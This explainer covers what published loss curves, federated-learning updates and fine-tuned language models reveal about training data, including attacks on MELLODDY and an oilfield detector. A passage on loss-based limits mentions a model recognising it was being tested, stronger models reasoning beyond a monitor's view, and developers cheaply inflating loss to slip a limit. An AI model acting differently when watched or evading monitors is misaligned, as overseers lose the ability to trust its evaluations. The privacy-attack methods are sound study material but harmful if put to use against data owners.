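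Suppose a rival estimates that one Claude model took 1 × 10²⁶ operations to train and its successor took 2 × 10²⁶, while the true figures were 0.5 × 10²⁶ and 0.7 × 10²⁶. The rival thinks compute doubled, but it grew by a factor of only 1.4. If the fall in loss was equivalent to using 2.8 times more compute, better methods contributed a factor of 2.8 / 1.4 = 2.0, while the rival would calculate 2.8 / 2 = 1.4. If the rival had overestimated both runs by the same factor, the errors would have cancelled out.

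Kaplan attributes most of the recent growth in capability to algorithmic progress. He still calls compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research, because experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning all use it.

The correction itself vaguely reveals something about training methods, since a rival that had assumed larger training runs now knows that Anthropic's methods are more efficient than it thought. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) reports McCandlish's clarification that the limit of 10²⁶ covers reinforcement learning as well as pretraining. Vladimir Nesov replied that "most" leaves room for exceptions. He guessed that Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, exceeded the limit and that several smaller Opus models fell below it.

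### Reading loss and test scores together

Kaplan published capability scores alongside the losses, using Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's index. Together, the two series show a reader roughly which stage of training produced each gain. These are some of the figures that 机器之心 took from the charts:

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
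| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.250 | 169.9 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 0.237 | 179.4 |
| Unreleased Anthropic model, November 2026 | 0.225 | 186.3 |

Anthropic's and OpenAI's losses are not comparable, because each company tests on its own text. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, reports Kaplan's warning that only the shapes of the curves can be compared. The scores are not strictly comparable either, since Anthropic tested its own models at their best internal settings and OpenAI's at public settings.

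The table is useful for comparing models from the same company. GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same loss but differ by 15.5 points in capability, so the gain came after pretraining. Their matching losses also suggest that they share a pretrained model, and the three Claude Sonnets may share one too. Readers of Agri Stats reports similarly used matching figures to link plants across reports, but the evidence is weaker here. All of Anthropic's published losses lie between 0.225 and 0.313, so two separately trained models could easily agree to three decimal places.

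Figures for unreleased models show how far a developer's private work is ahead of its products. In August, Anthropic had an internal model with a loss of 0.238, almost the same as that of Fable 5.2, which it released later. A rival could infer that Anthropic's pretraining had reached that level before any customer could use a model of that quality. Anthropic's November internal model scored 6.9 points higher than Fable 5.2.

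Test scores alone support rougher inferences. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), a forum thread running since that year, a pseudonymous writer observes that OpenAI's rate of improvement on Epoch AI's index roughly doubled in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, and that Anthropic's roughly doubled in late 2025. The writer asks whether Anthropic simply scaled up reinforcement learning later than OpenAI did. Better pretraining may explain part of Anthropic's speedup, because Techkoll reports that METR found Anthropic's loss also seemed to fall faster in 2026, though less clearly than OpenAI's.

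### Loss as a limit on AI development

Pachocki wants developers to adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements. A developer would not cross a limit until it could understand and monitor its models well enough to meet a set milestone. He argues that models soon reach the top of ordinary benchmarks, while falling loss has continued to predict new abilities for years. Developers can also measure loss before reinforcement learning begins.

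Kaplan calls loss an excellent research tool but objects to it as a limit on three grounds:

- **Loss does not reflect reinforcement learning.** A limit between 0.88 and 0.90 would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, which scored 12 points higher.
- **Developers could make the loss look worse at almost no cost.** They could change how they finish a training run, or test on text in an unfamiliar format, without hurting the final product. Customers do not pay for a low loss, so they would not notice. A developer that wanted a lower capability score would have to sell a worse model or lie.
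- **A limit would push developers towards heavier reinforcement learning on smaller models.** Kaplan considers this riskier, because a badly designed reward can teach a model to misbehave.

Anthropic's evidence for the third objection is thin. In automated audits of four models that went through the same later training, the misbehaviour score fell from 3.19 for the smallest to 2.67 for the largest. The largest was also the most likely to recognise that it was being tested, and Kaplan acknowledges that this may explain its better score. He also concedes OpenAI's opposing concern that models with stronger pretraining can do more reasoning without writing it down, which makes them harder to monitor.

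The second objection also implies that a limit would make the published curve less informative to rivals, because a high loss could then mean either weak methods or a deliberate choice. Kaplan would keep loss as an early warning and add capability scores, tests of whether models can evade monitoring, and measures of how much AI is speeding up AI research.

### What developers say about the commercial cost

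Pachocki acknowledged that publishing the record "gives competitors a clearer picture of where we stand" but judged the need for shared safety measures more urgent. Kaplan observed that laboratories rarely share this kind of data and said he was responding in kind. Mowshowitz thanked OpenAI for accepting "a real cost to itself" and urged other developers, including Google, to follow. At first, he would accept figures that outsiders cannot compare between companies, because the trend within one family of models matters most.

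A limit on all developers would be easier to enforce if they all used the same test. But a shared test would let rivals compare the levels of each other's losses as well as the trends, so it would reveal more than the curves that OpenAI and Anthropic published.

A confidential evaluator could see the figures without publishing them. METR has published a redacted report on Anthropic. Nathan Calvin, whom Mowshowitz quotes, strongly suspects that the full version contains loss figures like OpenAI's, though he says he has no inside information. According to 机器之心, Anthropic and OpenAI have also committed to giving independent evaluators access similar to that of employees and letting them test unreleased models.

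Scores and dates can give clues about models whose names are withheld. METR had plotted some of Anthropic's models under labels such as "Model 2" and "Model 3 Early". In *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026) noticed that these two had the same dates as public models and took each to be a version of the same pretrained model as its public counterpart. The scores within each pair differed by 1.6 to 1.7 points, or about three weeks of progress at the trend of 29 points a year. dprkay also guessed that "Model 4" belonged to the Mythos family, based on its high score and the usual interval between Anthropic's releases.

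## MELLODDY: ten drug companies training a shared model

Between 2019 and 2022, ten drug companies trained part of a model together by exchanging updates computed from some of their most closely guarded data. The European Union and the drug industry paid for the project, called MELLODDY (Machine Learning Ledger Orchestration for Drug Discovery). Its participants also studied how one company might use the joint model to spy on another.

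### The companies and their data

*Industry-Scale Orchestrated Federated Learning for Drug Discovery* (Oldenhof, Ács et al., 2022) describes the platform. The companies included Amgen, AstraZeneca, Bayer, Boehringer Ingelheim, Janssen, Merck KGaA, Novartis and Servier. Universities and technology firms also took part, including Owkin, which managed the aggregator.

Drug companies run laboratory tests, called assays, to see whether small molecules act on a target, usually a protein involved in a disease, or cause harm. A model trained on the results can predict how an untested molecule will behave, which helps chemists decide what to make next. But each company has tried only a few of its molecules in any one assay, so a table of every molecule against every assay would have results in far less than 1 per cent of its cells.

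The project's main results paper, *MELLODDY* (2022), reports more than 2.6 billion measurements on over 21 million molecules in more than 40,000 assays. Most of the measurements came from quick screening at a single concentration. About 100 million came from slower tests at several concentrations, whose results the companies mainly wanted to predict. The companies treat the data as trade secrets because patents do not yet protect most of it.

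### A shared trunk and private heads

The model's input is a fingerprint, a list of 32,000 zeros and ones in which each one marks a chemical substructure that the molecule contains. The model turns the fingerprint *x* into an intermediate list of numbers, *h*, and then into company *k*'s predictions, *ŷ*ₖ:

$$h = \sigma(W_0\,x), \qquad \hat{y}_k = W_k\,h .$$

Here σ is a simple non-linear function. The weights *W*₀ form the trunk, which all ten companies trained together. The weights *W*ₖ form company *k*'s head, which never left that company. A trunk with 6,000 units has 32,000 × 6,000 = 192 million weights, and in each round every company computed one update to these weights from a batch of its own molecules.

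A head has one output for each prediction task, so its size alone would show how many tasks a company was working on. Sharing heads would also have helped the companies little, because they seldom use the same assay procedures. The platform, however, allowed companies to share a head for commercial assays that outside laboratories run for many clients. Before loading its data, each company removed the names of its assays and targets, so the platform identified them only by column number.

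### Why one compound can reveal a research programme

Pejo, Remeli and colleagues (2022), in *Collaborative Drug Discovery*, did the risk analysis that the project relied on. Their main concern was that a rival could find out that a company had a particular compound in its training data, which could indicate what drugs it was developing. Such a leak would expose both a record-level secret and a firm-level secret. If a company designs a molecule to block a cancer protein and finds that one of its partners has already tested it, it learns that a competitor is probably working on the same protein. It might then rush to file a patent or abandon the programme.

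*Splitting chemical structure data sets for federated privacy-preserving machine learning*, a paper from the project, explains that the companies could not compute which of one partner's molecules were similar to another's, because that information was itself sensitive.

Pejo and colleagues rated the severity of exposing a compound four out of four, the same as exposing an unpublished target. They rated the aggregator's reconstruction of the trunk three. They tested only the risk of exposing a compound. An attacker needs a compound's structure to test for it, but can test any molecule in the attacker's own library or any that a chemist has drawn on a computer.

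The analysis considered two kinds of attacker, the aggregator and the companies. Pejo and colleagues assumed that both would be honest but curious, since a company that sabotaged the training would also spoil its own model. The analysis left out hackers, cloud providers and drug companies outside the project. MELLODDY used secure aggregation, with an extra layer of masking that only the companies could remove, so the aggregator could not read even the sum of the updates. The companies remained a threat because each received the combined update in every round and the finished trunk at the end.

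### Testing the finished trunk

Pejo and colleagues first tried membership inference on the trunk's output, with an attack that runs as follows:

1. The attacker trains a copy of the trunk on data like the companies' own.
2. It records the copy's output for molecules that were in the training data and for others that were not.
3. It trains a classifier to tell the two groups apart.
4. It applies the classifier to the real trunk's output for the molecule it is curious about.

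They simulated ten companies by splitting up ChEMBL, a public database of test results. The classifier was right 62 per cent of the time, against 50 per cent for guessing. They appear to have measured this on the copy itself, which is easier than applying the classifier to another trunk. The attacker also needs a large set of suitable data, which a drug company has and the aggregator does not. On this evidence, the finished trunk leaks only a little about an average molecule.

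### Tracing a molecule through the combined updates

The updates leak more, because fingerprints consist almost entirely of zeros. In the ChEMBL data, a molecule has on average fewer than 70 ones among its 32,000 positions. The gradient for the weight that connects position *i* to unit *j* is

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial w_{ij}} = x_i\,\delta_j ,$$

where *L* is the loss and δⱼ measures how the loss responds to unit *j*. If the molecule has a zero at position *i*, all the gradients for that position are zero too.

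An attacker can therefore check whether a molecule was in the batch by looking only at the positions where its fingerprint has ones. If the combined gradients at any of these positions are zero, the molecule was almost certainly not in the batch. Pejo and colleagues flagged a molecule as present if more than half of the gradients were non-zero at every such position. The attacker doesn't need training data or a second model.

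They repeated the test for 200 molecules, using 50 batches that contained each molecule and 50 that did not. The attack was right 82 per cent of the time. It detected the molecule every time it was present, but 26 per cent of its positive results were wrong, so it raised a false alarm for about 35 per cent of the batches without the molecule. False alarms happen when other molecules in the batch together cover all the same positions as the tested molecule.

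In practice, most of the molecules an attacker tries will not be in the batch, so false alarms matter more than in the experiment. Suppose a rival checks 10,000 molecules and 100 of them are in the batch. The test flags all 100, along with about 3,500 of the others, so fewer than 3 per cent of the flagged molecules are in the batch. Watching many rounds would help the rival separate the true positives from the false ones, though Pejo and colleagues did not measure by how much.

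The false-alarm rate also depends on the molecule. If a molecule has a feature that appears in only 1 per cent of other batches, its false-alarm rate is at most 1 per cent. Unusual molecules are therefore the easiest to trace, and they are often the ones a company most wants to hide.

Oldenhof and colleagues put the accuracy of such attacks above 90 per cent when the attacker has a single company's update. They cite Pejo and colleagues, whose experiments cover only combined updates. The nearest figure in that paper is 93 per cent, an estimate of the chance that at least one of the two attacks works, calculated as 1 − (1 − 0.82) × (1 − 0.6). This treats accuracy as a probability of success, and by the same formula two attacks that guessed at random would score 75 per cent. Still, one company's update should be easier to attack than the sum of ten companies' updates, because fewer other molecules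 could cause false alarms.

### Finding out which company has the molecule

A rival that sees only the combined update can learn that one of its nine partners used a molecule, but not which partner. This gives some protection, though the rival may know from patents and publications which partner specialises in that type of chemistry.

The protection fails if a company leaves. Pejo and colleagues simulated a departure and tested for one of the departing company's molecules before and after. They detected it in 26 of the 30 passes through the data before the company left and in none of the 30 afterwards. Such a result would occur by chance about 4 times in 10 trillion. A company that joins partway through exposes itself in the same way.

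This is a form of differencing, and secure aggregation does not prevent it. But the single example they report may make the attack look more effective than it usually is. With a false-alarm rate of 35 per cent, 30 passes without a false alarm would be extremely unlikely, so the molecule was probably much easier to trace than most.

MELLODDY addressed this partly through contracts. Oldenhof and colleagues suggest letting companies join or leave only in groups, so that if three left together, a rival would have three possible companies to consider instead of one. The platform also required all ten companies to stay connected throughout a run.

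### Protections and what they cost

Differential privacy is the only proven defence against tracing a molecule to a departing company, provided it protects each company's whole dataset. Pejo and colleagues tested a weaker version that protects single records, and trained one model on all the data in one place to give it the best chance. With a little noise, the model improved slightly, but ε was 184,365, which is too large to guarantee any privacy. With ten times as much noise, ε fell to 7.3 and the model became useless.

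They then tried cheaper methods with no formal guarantee. Larger batches and dropout, which ignores a random share of the inputs during training, both made molecules harder to trace, at a small cost in model accuracy. They also tested sending only part of each update:

| What each company sends | Model's accuracy | Attack on the trunk | Attack on combined updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 70.8% | 62.0% | 82.4% |
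| Only values above a small threshold | 73.4% | 54.0% | 50.0% |
| The largest 20% of values | 55.1% | 58.6% | 50.6% |
| The largest 80% of values | 55.1% | 55.3% | 66.3% |
| A random 20% of values | 54.3% | 60.4% | 50.0% |
| A random 80% of values | 55.5% | 59.5% | 59.5% |

Thresholding stopped the attack on updates and improved the model, but MELLODDY used the random method, in which all companies send the same randomly chosen positions. Secure aggregation hides which values are zero, so the companies could not save bandwidth by leaving out different positions. Oldenhof and colleagues expected only a minor loss of accuracy, although in the small experiment the model's accuracy fell from 71 per cent to about 55.

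The 50 per cent scores for the random method are also misleading. The trunk in the experiment had 40 units, so each fingerprint position has 40 gradients. If companies send a random 20 per cent, only about eight arrive, and a test that requires more than half of the 40 to be non-zero can never succeed. But every company knows which positions the group has chosen, so a rival could instead require more than half of the eight that were sent, and the attack would probably work much as before. Thresholding does destroy information by removing small values, but it also leaves fewer than 10 per cent of the gradients non-zero, so part of its apparent success may also come from the test's fixed requirement. Pejo and colleagues did not test an attacker who adapts to the defence.

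### What the companies gained

All ten companies got better predictions than they could achieve alone. The project measured the gain as a share of the remaining distance to a perfect score:

$$\text{gain} = \frac{s_{\text{joint}} - s_{\text{own}}}{1 - s_{\text{own}}} .$$

The typical gain was 4 per cent for deciding whether a molecule is active and 2 per cent for estimating how active it is. *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Drug Discovery*, a 2026 review, calls the improvements modest and puts the companies' own starting scores on the first task at 0.6 to 0.8. A company that started at 0.70 would have closed 4 per cent of the gap to a perfect score of 1, reaching 0.70 + 0.04 × 0.30 = 0.712.

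The range of molecules for which the model could make confident predictions grew by more, about 10 per cent according to Oldenhof and colleagues and 12 per cent according to the review. This wider range may matter more to chemists, who often want to explore unfamiliar molecules. Gains were also much larger for tests of safety and of how the body absorbs and processes a drug. Adding data continued to help, but by less and less.

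Small contributors gained more from MELLODDY than large ones, according to Andrew Buchanan, a former AstraZeneca scientist. He told Amsen (2026), in *Pharma Learns to Share as Their AI Demands More Data*, that "if you put a lot of data in, you didn't get much out". A company with a very large library therefore risked exposing the most compounds for the smallest gain.

### Was the remaining risk acceptable?

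Pejo and colleagues concluded that the risk of exposing a compound was serious enough to need countermeasures. They rated the likelihood of exposure as negligible when dropout, larger batches and thresholding were used. Oldenhof and colleagues judged that secure aggregation and legal controls together made the remaining risks acceptable. An outside security firm audited the platform, all the companies approved it, and at least three of them had to review any later change to the code.

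The audit is good evidence that nobody could simply read another company's files, but the evidence about what could be inferred from updates is much weaker. The simulated companies had about 265,000 samples in total, compared with some 20 million compounds in the real project, and the trunk had 40 units, where a typical one has 6,000. More data usually makes each molecule harder to detect, but a bigger trunk can memorise more, so the real leak could have been smaller or larger. Pejo and colleagues warn that their attacks may perform differently on private data.

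They also reasoned that if an attacker cannot tell whether one molecule was in the data, more ambitious attacks will probably fail too. This is plausible for attacks that reconstruct molecules, but less so for attacks that seek firm-level secrets. A rival may not care about any single molecule if it can tell that a partner has begun testing thousands with a particular chemical core. The experiments also did not cover unpublished targets or collusion between companies. Nine colluding companies could subtract their own updates from the total to get the tenth's.

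Another weakness is that success was measured by average accuracy. An attack can identify a few molecules with near certainty and do no better than guessing on the rest. If it identifies 6 per cent of the training molecules this way, its average accuracy is only about 51.5 per cent. So the 54 per cent attack accuracy that remained for the trunk after thresholding does not show that every compound was safe.

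### Valuable molecules are easier to identify

In *Publishing Neural Networks in Drug Discovery Might Compromise Training Data Privacy*, Krüger, Östman and colleagues (2024), including AstraZeneca scientists, counted how many training molecules an attacker could identify with no false alarms. Average accuracy does not show this number. The attacker saw only a finished model's outputs, as a customer of an online prediction service might. One of their two attacks, the likelihood ratio attack, compares the model's response to a molecule with the responses of similar models trained with and without that molecule.

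One model was trained on 859 molecules to predict which substances pass from the blood into the brain. For most versions of the model, the attack identified between 9 and 26 of those molecules, compared with 2 expected by chance. In one typical case it identified 23. Adding a different attack raised this to 53, and accepting ten false alarms raised the first attack's total to 100.

Of the 23 molecules, 21 belonged to the rarer of the two classes, those that do not reach the brain. In two larger data sets, with 48,837 and 137,853 molecules, the rarer class made up 4 or 5 per cent of the molecules, and for some versions of the model they were detected at up to 20 times the overall rate. In one of these data sets, the rare molecules were those that had stood out in a large screening test, and a company is likely to pursue such molecules.

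The overall detection rate fell as the data sets grew, and in the two larger ones only one of the two attacks beat chance. This is reassuring for MELLODDY, although detecting even one molecule in 10,000 would mean detecting 2,000 of its 20 million. Models that represent a molecule as a graph of atoms and bonds had detection rates about two-thirds lower than those using other formats, including fingerprints like MELLODDY's, with no clear loss of performance.

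A MELLODDY company could not run these attacks on a partner's private head, because it never saw the head's output. The attacks would matter if a company published its finished model or shared a head for common assays. Lhasa Limited, a British charity that acts as an intermediary for drug companies, runs a project called Effiris that shares outputs on purpose. According to Lhasa's *Using privacy preserving federated learning to enable pre competitive cross industry knowledge* (2023), the companies send in predictions from models trained on their own data. Lhasa combines the predictions and returns the result, which members use to train new models. Members never exchange model updates, so they cannot use updates to trace fingerprints, but the predictions could still leak information about the confidential data.

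### Joint training in 2025 and 2026

The largest recent effort concerns the three-dimensional structures of proteins bound to drug molecules, for which public data are scarce. Apheris, a German company, runs the AI Structural Biology Network, a group of nine drug companies. Five of them, AbbVie, Astex, Bristol Myers Squibb, Johnson & Johnson and Takeda, jointly trained OpenFold3, an open model from Mohammed AlQuraishi's laboratory at Columbia University that predicts such structures.

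They used 20,167 private structures. Apheris' *AlphaFold is running out of data* reports a test on 1,056 structures not used in training. The share of drug molecules the model placed correctly rose from 28.9 to 46.8 per cent, and the share of good predictions for the surface where drug and protein meet from 35.6 to 52.1 per cent. The joint model also beat every version trained on one company's data alone, according to Apheris' *AI Structural Biology (AISB) Network*. The figures come from the organiser, but the gain is much larger than MELLODDY's, so companies have more reason to accept some risk.

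The exposure may also be greater. A structure shows the compound and its target together, while MELLODDY kept target names off its platform. Each company contributed only several thousand structures, and Krüger and colleagues found that small data sets leak the most. With five contributors, a company that detects another's structure has four possible sources to consider instead of nine. The participating companies also own the joint model's weights, so each can examine the whole model for as long as it likes, and no part is kept in a private head.

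Apheris says that it tests its models against attacks and that they do not leak sensitive information, but it gives no detection rates. Its updates may be safer than MELLODDY's because Apheris has tested methods in which companies train for longer between exchanges, so each update mixes the effects of more records.

The risk depends partly on who receives the finished model. Amsen reported in April 2026 that the companies would train OpenFold3 to improve the public version. If they released the jointly trained weights, anyone could run membership tests on them, not just partners bound by contract.

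Four companies, AbbVie, AstraZeneca, Bristol Myers Squibb and Johnson & Johnson, are now training a model of how tightly small molecules bind to their targets, which is closer to what MELLODDY predicted. Five others are running a pilot called FAITE for antibodies and similar drugs. In Eli Lilly's TuneLab, by contrast, the organiser is itself a drug company with an interest in what the contributors are working on. Lilly lets smaller companies use its models and trains those models on their data in return. More than 600 applied, and about 50 had been accepted by April 2026.

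Ola Engkvist, an AstraZeneca chemist who worked on both MELLODDY and the study by Krüger and colleagues, suggested to Amsen that companies might do better to generate new data together and publish them. AstraZeneca has joined one such project, Ligand-AI, which measures how proteins interact with billions of small molecules. Data generated for publication don't need to be hidden, but a company will not contribute the molecules it is secretly developing.

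## An oilfield monitoring experiment: what one site's model update shows about that site

The drug companies in MELLODDY trained most of their model together but kept its last layer private. *PVBRF-ID* (Aljumaily, Allami and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment from October 2026 in which ten simulated oilfield sites shared every layer. The aggregator could tell from the last layer alone which kinds of cyberattack were most common at each site.

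### Ten sites and one intrusion detector

Oil companies run wellheads, gathering stations and pipeline segments that lie far apart, and intruders can attack the computer network at any of them. An intrusion detector is a classifier that labels each record of network traffic, called a flow, as normal or as a known type of attack. Only some of these attack types occur at any one site, so a detector trained on that site's traffic misses others. Operators are reluctant to pool traffic from different sites because bandwidth is limited and the traffic is sensitive.

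Aljumaily and colleagues drew about 223,000 flows from a public collection of industrial network traffic, not from real oilfields. The flows covered normal traffic and 14 types of attack. They set some aside for testing and divided the rest among the ten sites, giving each between 6,572 and 38,532 flows, of which 14 to 95 per cent were attacks. The model was a small neural network with 80 inputs, 24 hidden units and 15 outputs, one for each class. In each of 30 rounds, every site trained its copy of the model for 30 steps, using 128 flows per step, and sent in the resulting change. They repeated the experiment ten times.

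Joint training improved the sites' attack detection, as measured by macro-F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and gives rare attack types the same weight as common ones. A site training alone scored 0.536, ordinary federated averaging scored 0.706, and a model trained on all the data in one place scored 0.716. One site's detector caught 38 per cent of password attacks after training alone and 61 per cent after joint training.

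The researchers then acted as a curious aggregator during the first ten rounds. They looked only at the last layer's 15 biases (adjustable constants, one per class) in each update and compared how far each had moved with how common its class was at the site. The rank correlation was 0.81, where 1 means the two orderings are identical and 0 means they are unrelated.

They also tried two alternatives to plain averaging that protect the model from sabotage. Trimmed mean discards the highest and lowest values of each parameter, and multi-Krum keeps only the updates that most resemble one another. Both require the aggregator to read every update, so they leaked just as much:

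| What the attacker sees | Correlation with the true mix | Site's standout class in attacker's top three | Similar site correctly picked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Updates, plain averaging | 0.81 | 70% | 60% |
| Updates, trimmed mean | 0.81 | 69% | 57% |
| Updates, multi-Krum | 0.81 | 66% | 64% |
| One server's share | 0.00 | 20% | 29% |
| Both servers' shares | 0.81 | 70% | 60% |
| Guessing | 0 | 20% | 33% |

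In the last column, neighbours are sites with similar mixes of traffic, regardless of location. For a given site, the attacker picked the site with the most similar update, and the pick counted as correct if it was among the three sites whose actual traffic was most similar.

A list of the attacks on each site would help an intruder, or a competitor or insurer judging how well the operator defends itself. If one company owns all ten sites and runs the aggregator, it learns nothing it could not already look up. The leak matters when a contractor runs the aggregator or when the sites belong to different firms.

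### From a bias to a share

The attack works because of how a softmax classifier learns. For each class *k*, the last layer computes a score *u*ₖ by multiplying the previous layer's outputs by a set of weights and adding a bias, *b*ₖ. The softmax function turns the scores into probabilities:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{u_k}}{\sum_j e^{u_j}} .$$

If the record's true class is *y*, the usual loss is

$$\ell = -\ln p_y = -u_y + \ln\sum_j e^{u_j} .$$

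When *u*ₖ rises slightly, the first term changes at a rate of −1 if *k* is the true class and 0 if it is not. The second term changes at the rate *p*ₖ. The bias adds directly to the score, so its gradient is the same:

$$\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial b_k} = p_k - \mathbb{1}[k=y] .$$

The last symbol equals 1 for the true class and 0 for the others, so its average over all the records is the share of records in class *k*, or *s*ₖ. This proves the rule behind the earlier example of a site with 70 per cent bearing faults: the average gradient *g*ₖ is the average predicted probability minus the share. Rearranging gives

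$$s_k = \bar p_k - g_k .$$

If the model gives a class an average probability of 0.2 and the gradient is −0.4, the share is 0.2 − (−0.4) = 0.6.

Once training is under way, the aggregator can estimate the average prediction by running the model on a few records of its own. The weight gradients would be harder to use because they also depend on the previous layer's outputs, which the aggregator cannot see.

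### Why local training blurs the estimate

The formula is exact if a site sends the gradient from a single step. The oilfield sites took 30 steps before reporting. If the batches all have the same mix, the bias moves by

$$\Delta b_k = \eta\sum_{t=1}^{30}\left(s_k-\bar p_k^{(t)}\right),$$

where η is the learning rate, which sets the size of each step. Every step shifts the model towards the site's own mix, so the predictions approach the true shares and later steps add less.

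Suppose one class makes up 60 per cent of a site's records and four others 10 per cent each, and the learning rate is 0.1. For simplicity, assume the model starts by giving each class a probability of 0.2 and only the biases change. The first step raises the largest class's bias by 0.1 × (0.6 − 0.2) = 0.04. By the thirtieth step, the model gives that class a probability of about 0.42, so the step adds only 0.018. The 30 steps together raise the bias by about 0.86, compared with 1.2 if each had added as much as the first.

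An attacker who ignores this divides 0.86 by 0.1 × 30, gets an average gradient of about −0.29, and estimates the largest class's share at 0.2 + 0.29 = 49 per cent instead of 60. The same method puts each smaller class at 13 per cent instead of 10. The largest class still comes first, so these errors barely lower a rank correlation. In a real network the other weights also change, and the network learns some classes faster than others. This can change the order and may explain part of the gap between 0.81 and 1.

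A better-equipped attacker can undo much of the blurring with shadow training, the mock training runs that *Fed-Listing* uses. The aggregator usually knows the learning rate and number of steps, so it can blur its mock updates the same way as the real ones.

### Shadow training on graph models

*Fed-Listing* tested its attack on graph neural networks, which classify each item by its own features and those of the items linked to it. Ten contributors trained together for 50 rounds, and the attacker held a separate fifth of the data. One data set covered 13,752 computer products in ten categories, with links between products that Amazon customers buy together. The researchers added up the errors in the estimated shares, so a score of 0 is perfect and 2 is the worst possible.

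When contributors held random mixes of products, the total error was 0.225, or about two percentage points per category. Random guessing had an error of 1.05, and an earlier attack called Decaf had an error of 0.95. The last layer's updates were usually better evidence than the whole model's, and training the attack on them took up to 479 times less computing time.

The attack was less reliable against specialists. When each contributor held only one class, random guessing came closer than *Fed-Listing* on two of the four data sets, although the paper claims an advantage in such cases. Even so, an attacker could identify a specialist's class without any shadow training by checking the signs of the bias gradients early in training. If all of a firm's records belong to one class, only that class has a negative bias gradient, because every other class has a share of zero.

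The attacker also needs data similar to the contributors' own. Using artificial data instead raised the error for Amazon products from 0.225 to 0.713. A competitor in the same trade would have such data, but an outside technology firm running the aggregator might not.

Adding noise did little to weaken the attack until there was enough to badly damage the model. The model's accuracy fell from 70 to 47 per cent as the noise rose from 0.5 to 3 on the researchers' scale. Sending only the largest half of the values in each update weakened the attack with a smaller loss of accuracy.

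### Splitting each update between two servers

In the PVBRF-ID protocol, each site splits its update into two random-looking shares that add up to the original, and sends each share to a server run by a different organisation. When the attacker had only one server's share, its estimate had a correlation of 0.00 with the true mix. As the paper acknowledges, this result was certain in advance because a single share is a random number, so it shows only that the software works. If the two servers pool their shares, the correlation returns to 0.81.

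The two servers also check each update together, comparing its size and direction with those of an update computed from a small set of clean data. The check reveals to them only whether to accept the update. When two of the ten sites sent reversed and enlarged updates, the score under plain averaging fell to 0.091, while PVBRF-ID scored 0.696.

The decision to accept or reject an update can itself leak information about a site. With a strict size limit, the servers rejected 43.5 per cent of honest updates. They accepted 82 per cent of updates from the third of sites with the most typical traffic but only 34 per cent from the most unusual third, so a run of rejections would mark a site as unusual. With a looser limit, they rejected under 1 per cent, and the pattern disappeared.

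The servers publish the combined update and the list of accepted sites after every round, so rejections could also allow differencing, much as a company's departure did in MELLODDY. Aljumaily and colleagues leave testing such an attack for future work.

The protocol sends about 19 times as much data as plain averaging. For this tiny model that is only 1.7 megabytes a round, but it could be expensive for a remote wellhead on a satellite link. The researchers simulated some of the cryptographic steps, so the actual overhead could differ.

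### Counting labels in the combined update

Splitting hides individual updates but leaves the total visible. In Wang, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *Eavesdrop the Composition Proportion of Training Labels in Federated Learning*, the attacker is a fellow contributor who sees only successive versions of the shared model. The attack has three steps:

1. The attacker trains the current model separately on its own examples of each label and records how the weights leading to each output change.
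2. It measures how the same weights changed in the real shared model from one round to the next.
3. It calculates how many contributors must have held each label to produce that change.

With handwritten digits, training on a label raised the weights for that label by about 3.00 on average, and training on another label lowered them by about 0.25. Suppose ten contributors each hold one label, and their combined change to the weights for "7" is +7.25. If *x* of them hold sevens, then 3.00*x* − 0.25(10 − *x*) = 7.25, so *x* = 3.

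Rare labels are hard to detect because twelve contributors without the label cancel out one that has it. Wang and colleagues reduce the problem by ignoring the weights where this cancellation is strongest. The attacker also needs to know roughly how many contributors took part, how many labels each has and how many records per label.

The result describes the group, but a rare label can identify one member. Wang and colleagues point out that if few contributors ever hold a label, detecting it shows who took part in that round. In an oilfield consortium, if only one member uses a certain controller type, a label for attacks specific to that controller would point to that member.

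### Reading proportions from a finished language model

Property inference does not always require model updates. In *Can We Infer Confidential Properties of Training Data from LLMs?*, Huang, Yadav and colleagues (2025) targeted the data used to fine-tune a language model. Fine-tuning is extra training that adapts a general model to a particular business. They used conversations between patients and doctors and tried to recover facts such as the percentage of female patients.

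The simplest attack needs only the ability to send prompts. The attacker gives the model an opening such as "Hi, doctor, I have a medical question", has it write thousands of continuations, and counts how many describe a woman. The attack worked best on models that had learned to write both sides of the conversation. For one of these, based on Meta's Llama 3, the estimates were within 1.3 percentage points of the true share when that share was 30, 50 or 70 per cent. About 500 continuations were enough to bring the error below two points.

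Models trained only to write the doctor's replies leaked less about the proportion of women in their training data, because patients usually reveal their sex in their own messages. On the Llama 3 model, the simple attack's estimates were off by 6 to 24 points. An attacker with similar data did better by training about 40 shadow models on data with different proportions of women and learning how often each used words such as "ovaries" or "spotting". Those estimates were off by 7 to 11 points.

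Medical conditions come up on both sides of a conversation, and the simple attack recovered the shares of some of them from either kind of model. For the Llama 3 model trained on whole conversations, its estimates were within 0.6 percentage points of the true share for mental disorders (5.1 per cent) and within 1.8 points for digestive disorders (12.7 per cent), but 4.6 points off for childbirth (10.6 per cent). Huang and colleagues suspect that the original model's safety training makes it avoid the subject of childbirth.

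For example, a company's customer-service model could reveal that the company mainly serves people on low incomes. The company may want to hide this, and the model does not need the information to answer questions. The company could remove it by training on a sample with an ordinary mix of customers, but that would mean using less data.

### Recovering whole records from a gradient

Reconstruction aims at the records themselves, and in the simplest case it needs only division. A unit in a fully connected layer multiplies the input *x* by its weights *w* and adds a bias *b*. If *c* is the rate at which the loss changes with the result, the gradients for one record are

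$$\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial w} = c\,x, \qquad \frac{\partial \ell}{\partial b} = c, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \frac{\partial \ell/\partial w}{\partial \ell/\partial b} = x .$$

Suppose a sensor record has a pressure of 0.8 and a temperature of 0.3, both on a scale from 0 to 1, and *c* is 0.5. The weight gradients are 0.40 and 0.15, and the bias gradient is 0.5. Dividing each weight gradient by the bias gradient gives back 0.8 and 0.3 exactly.

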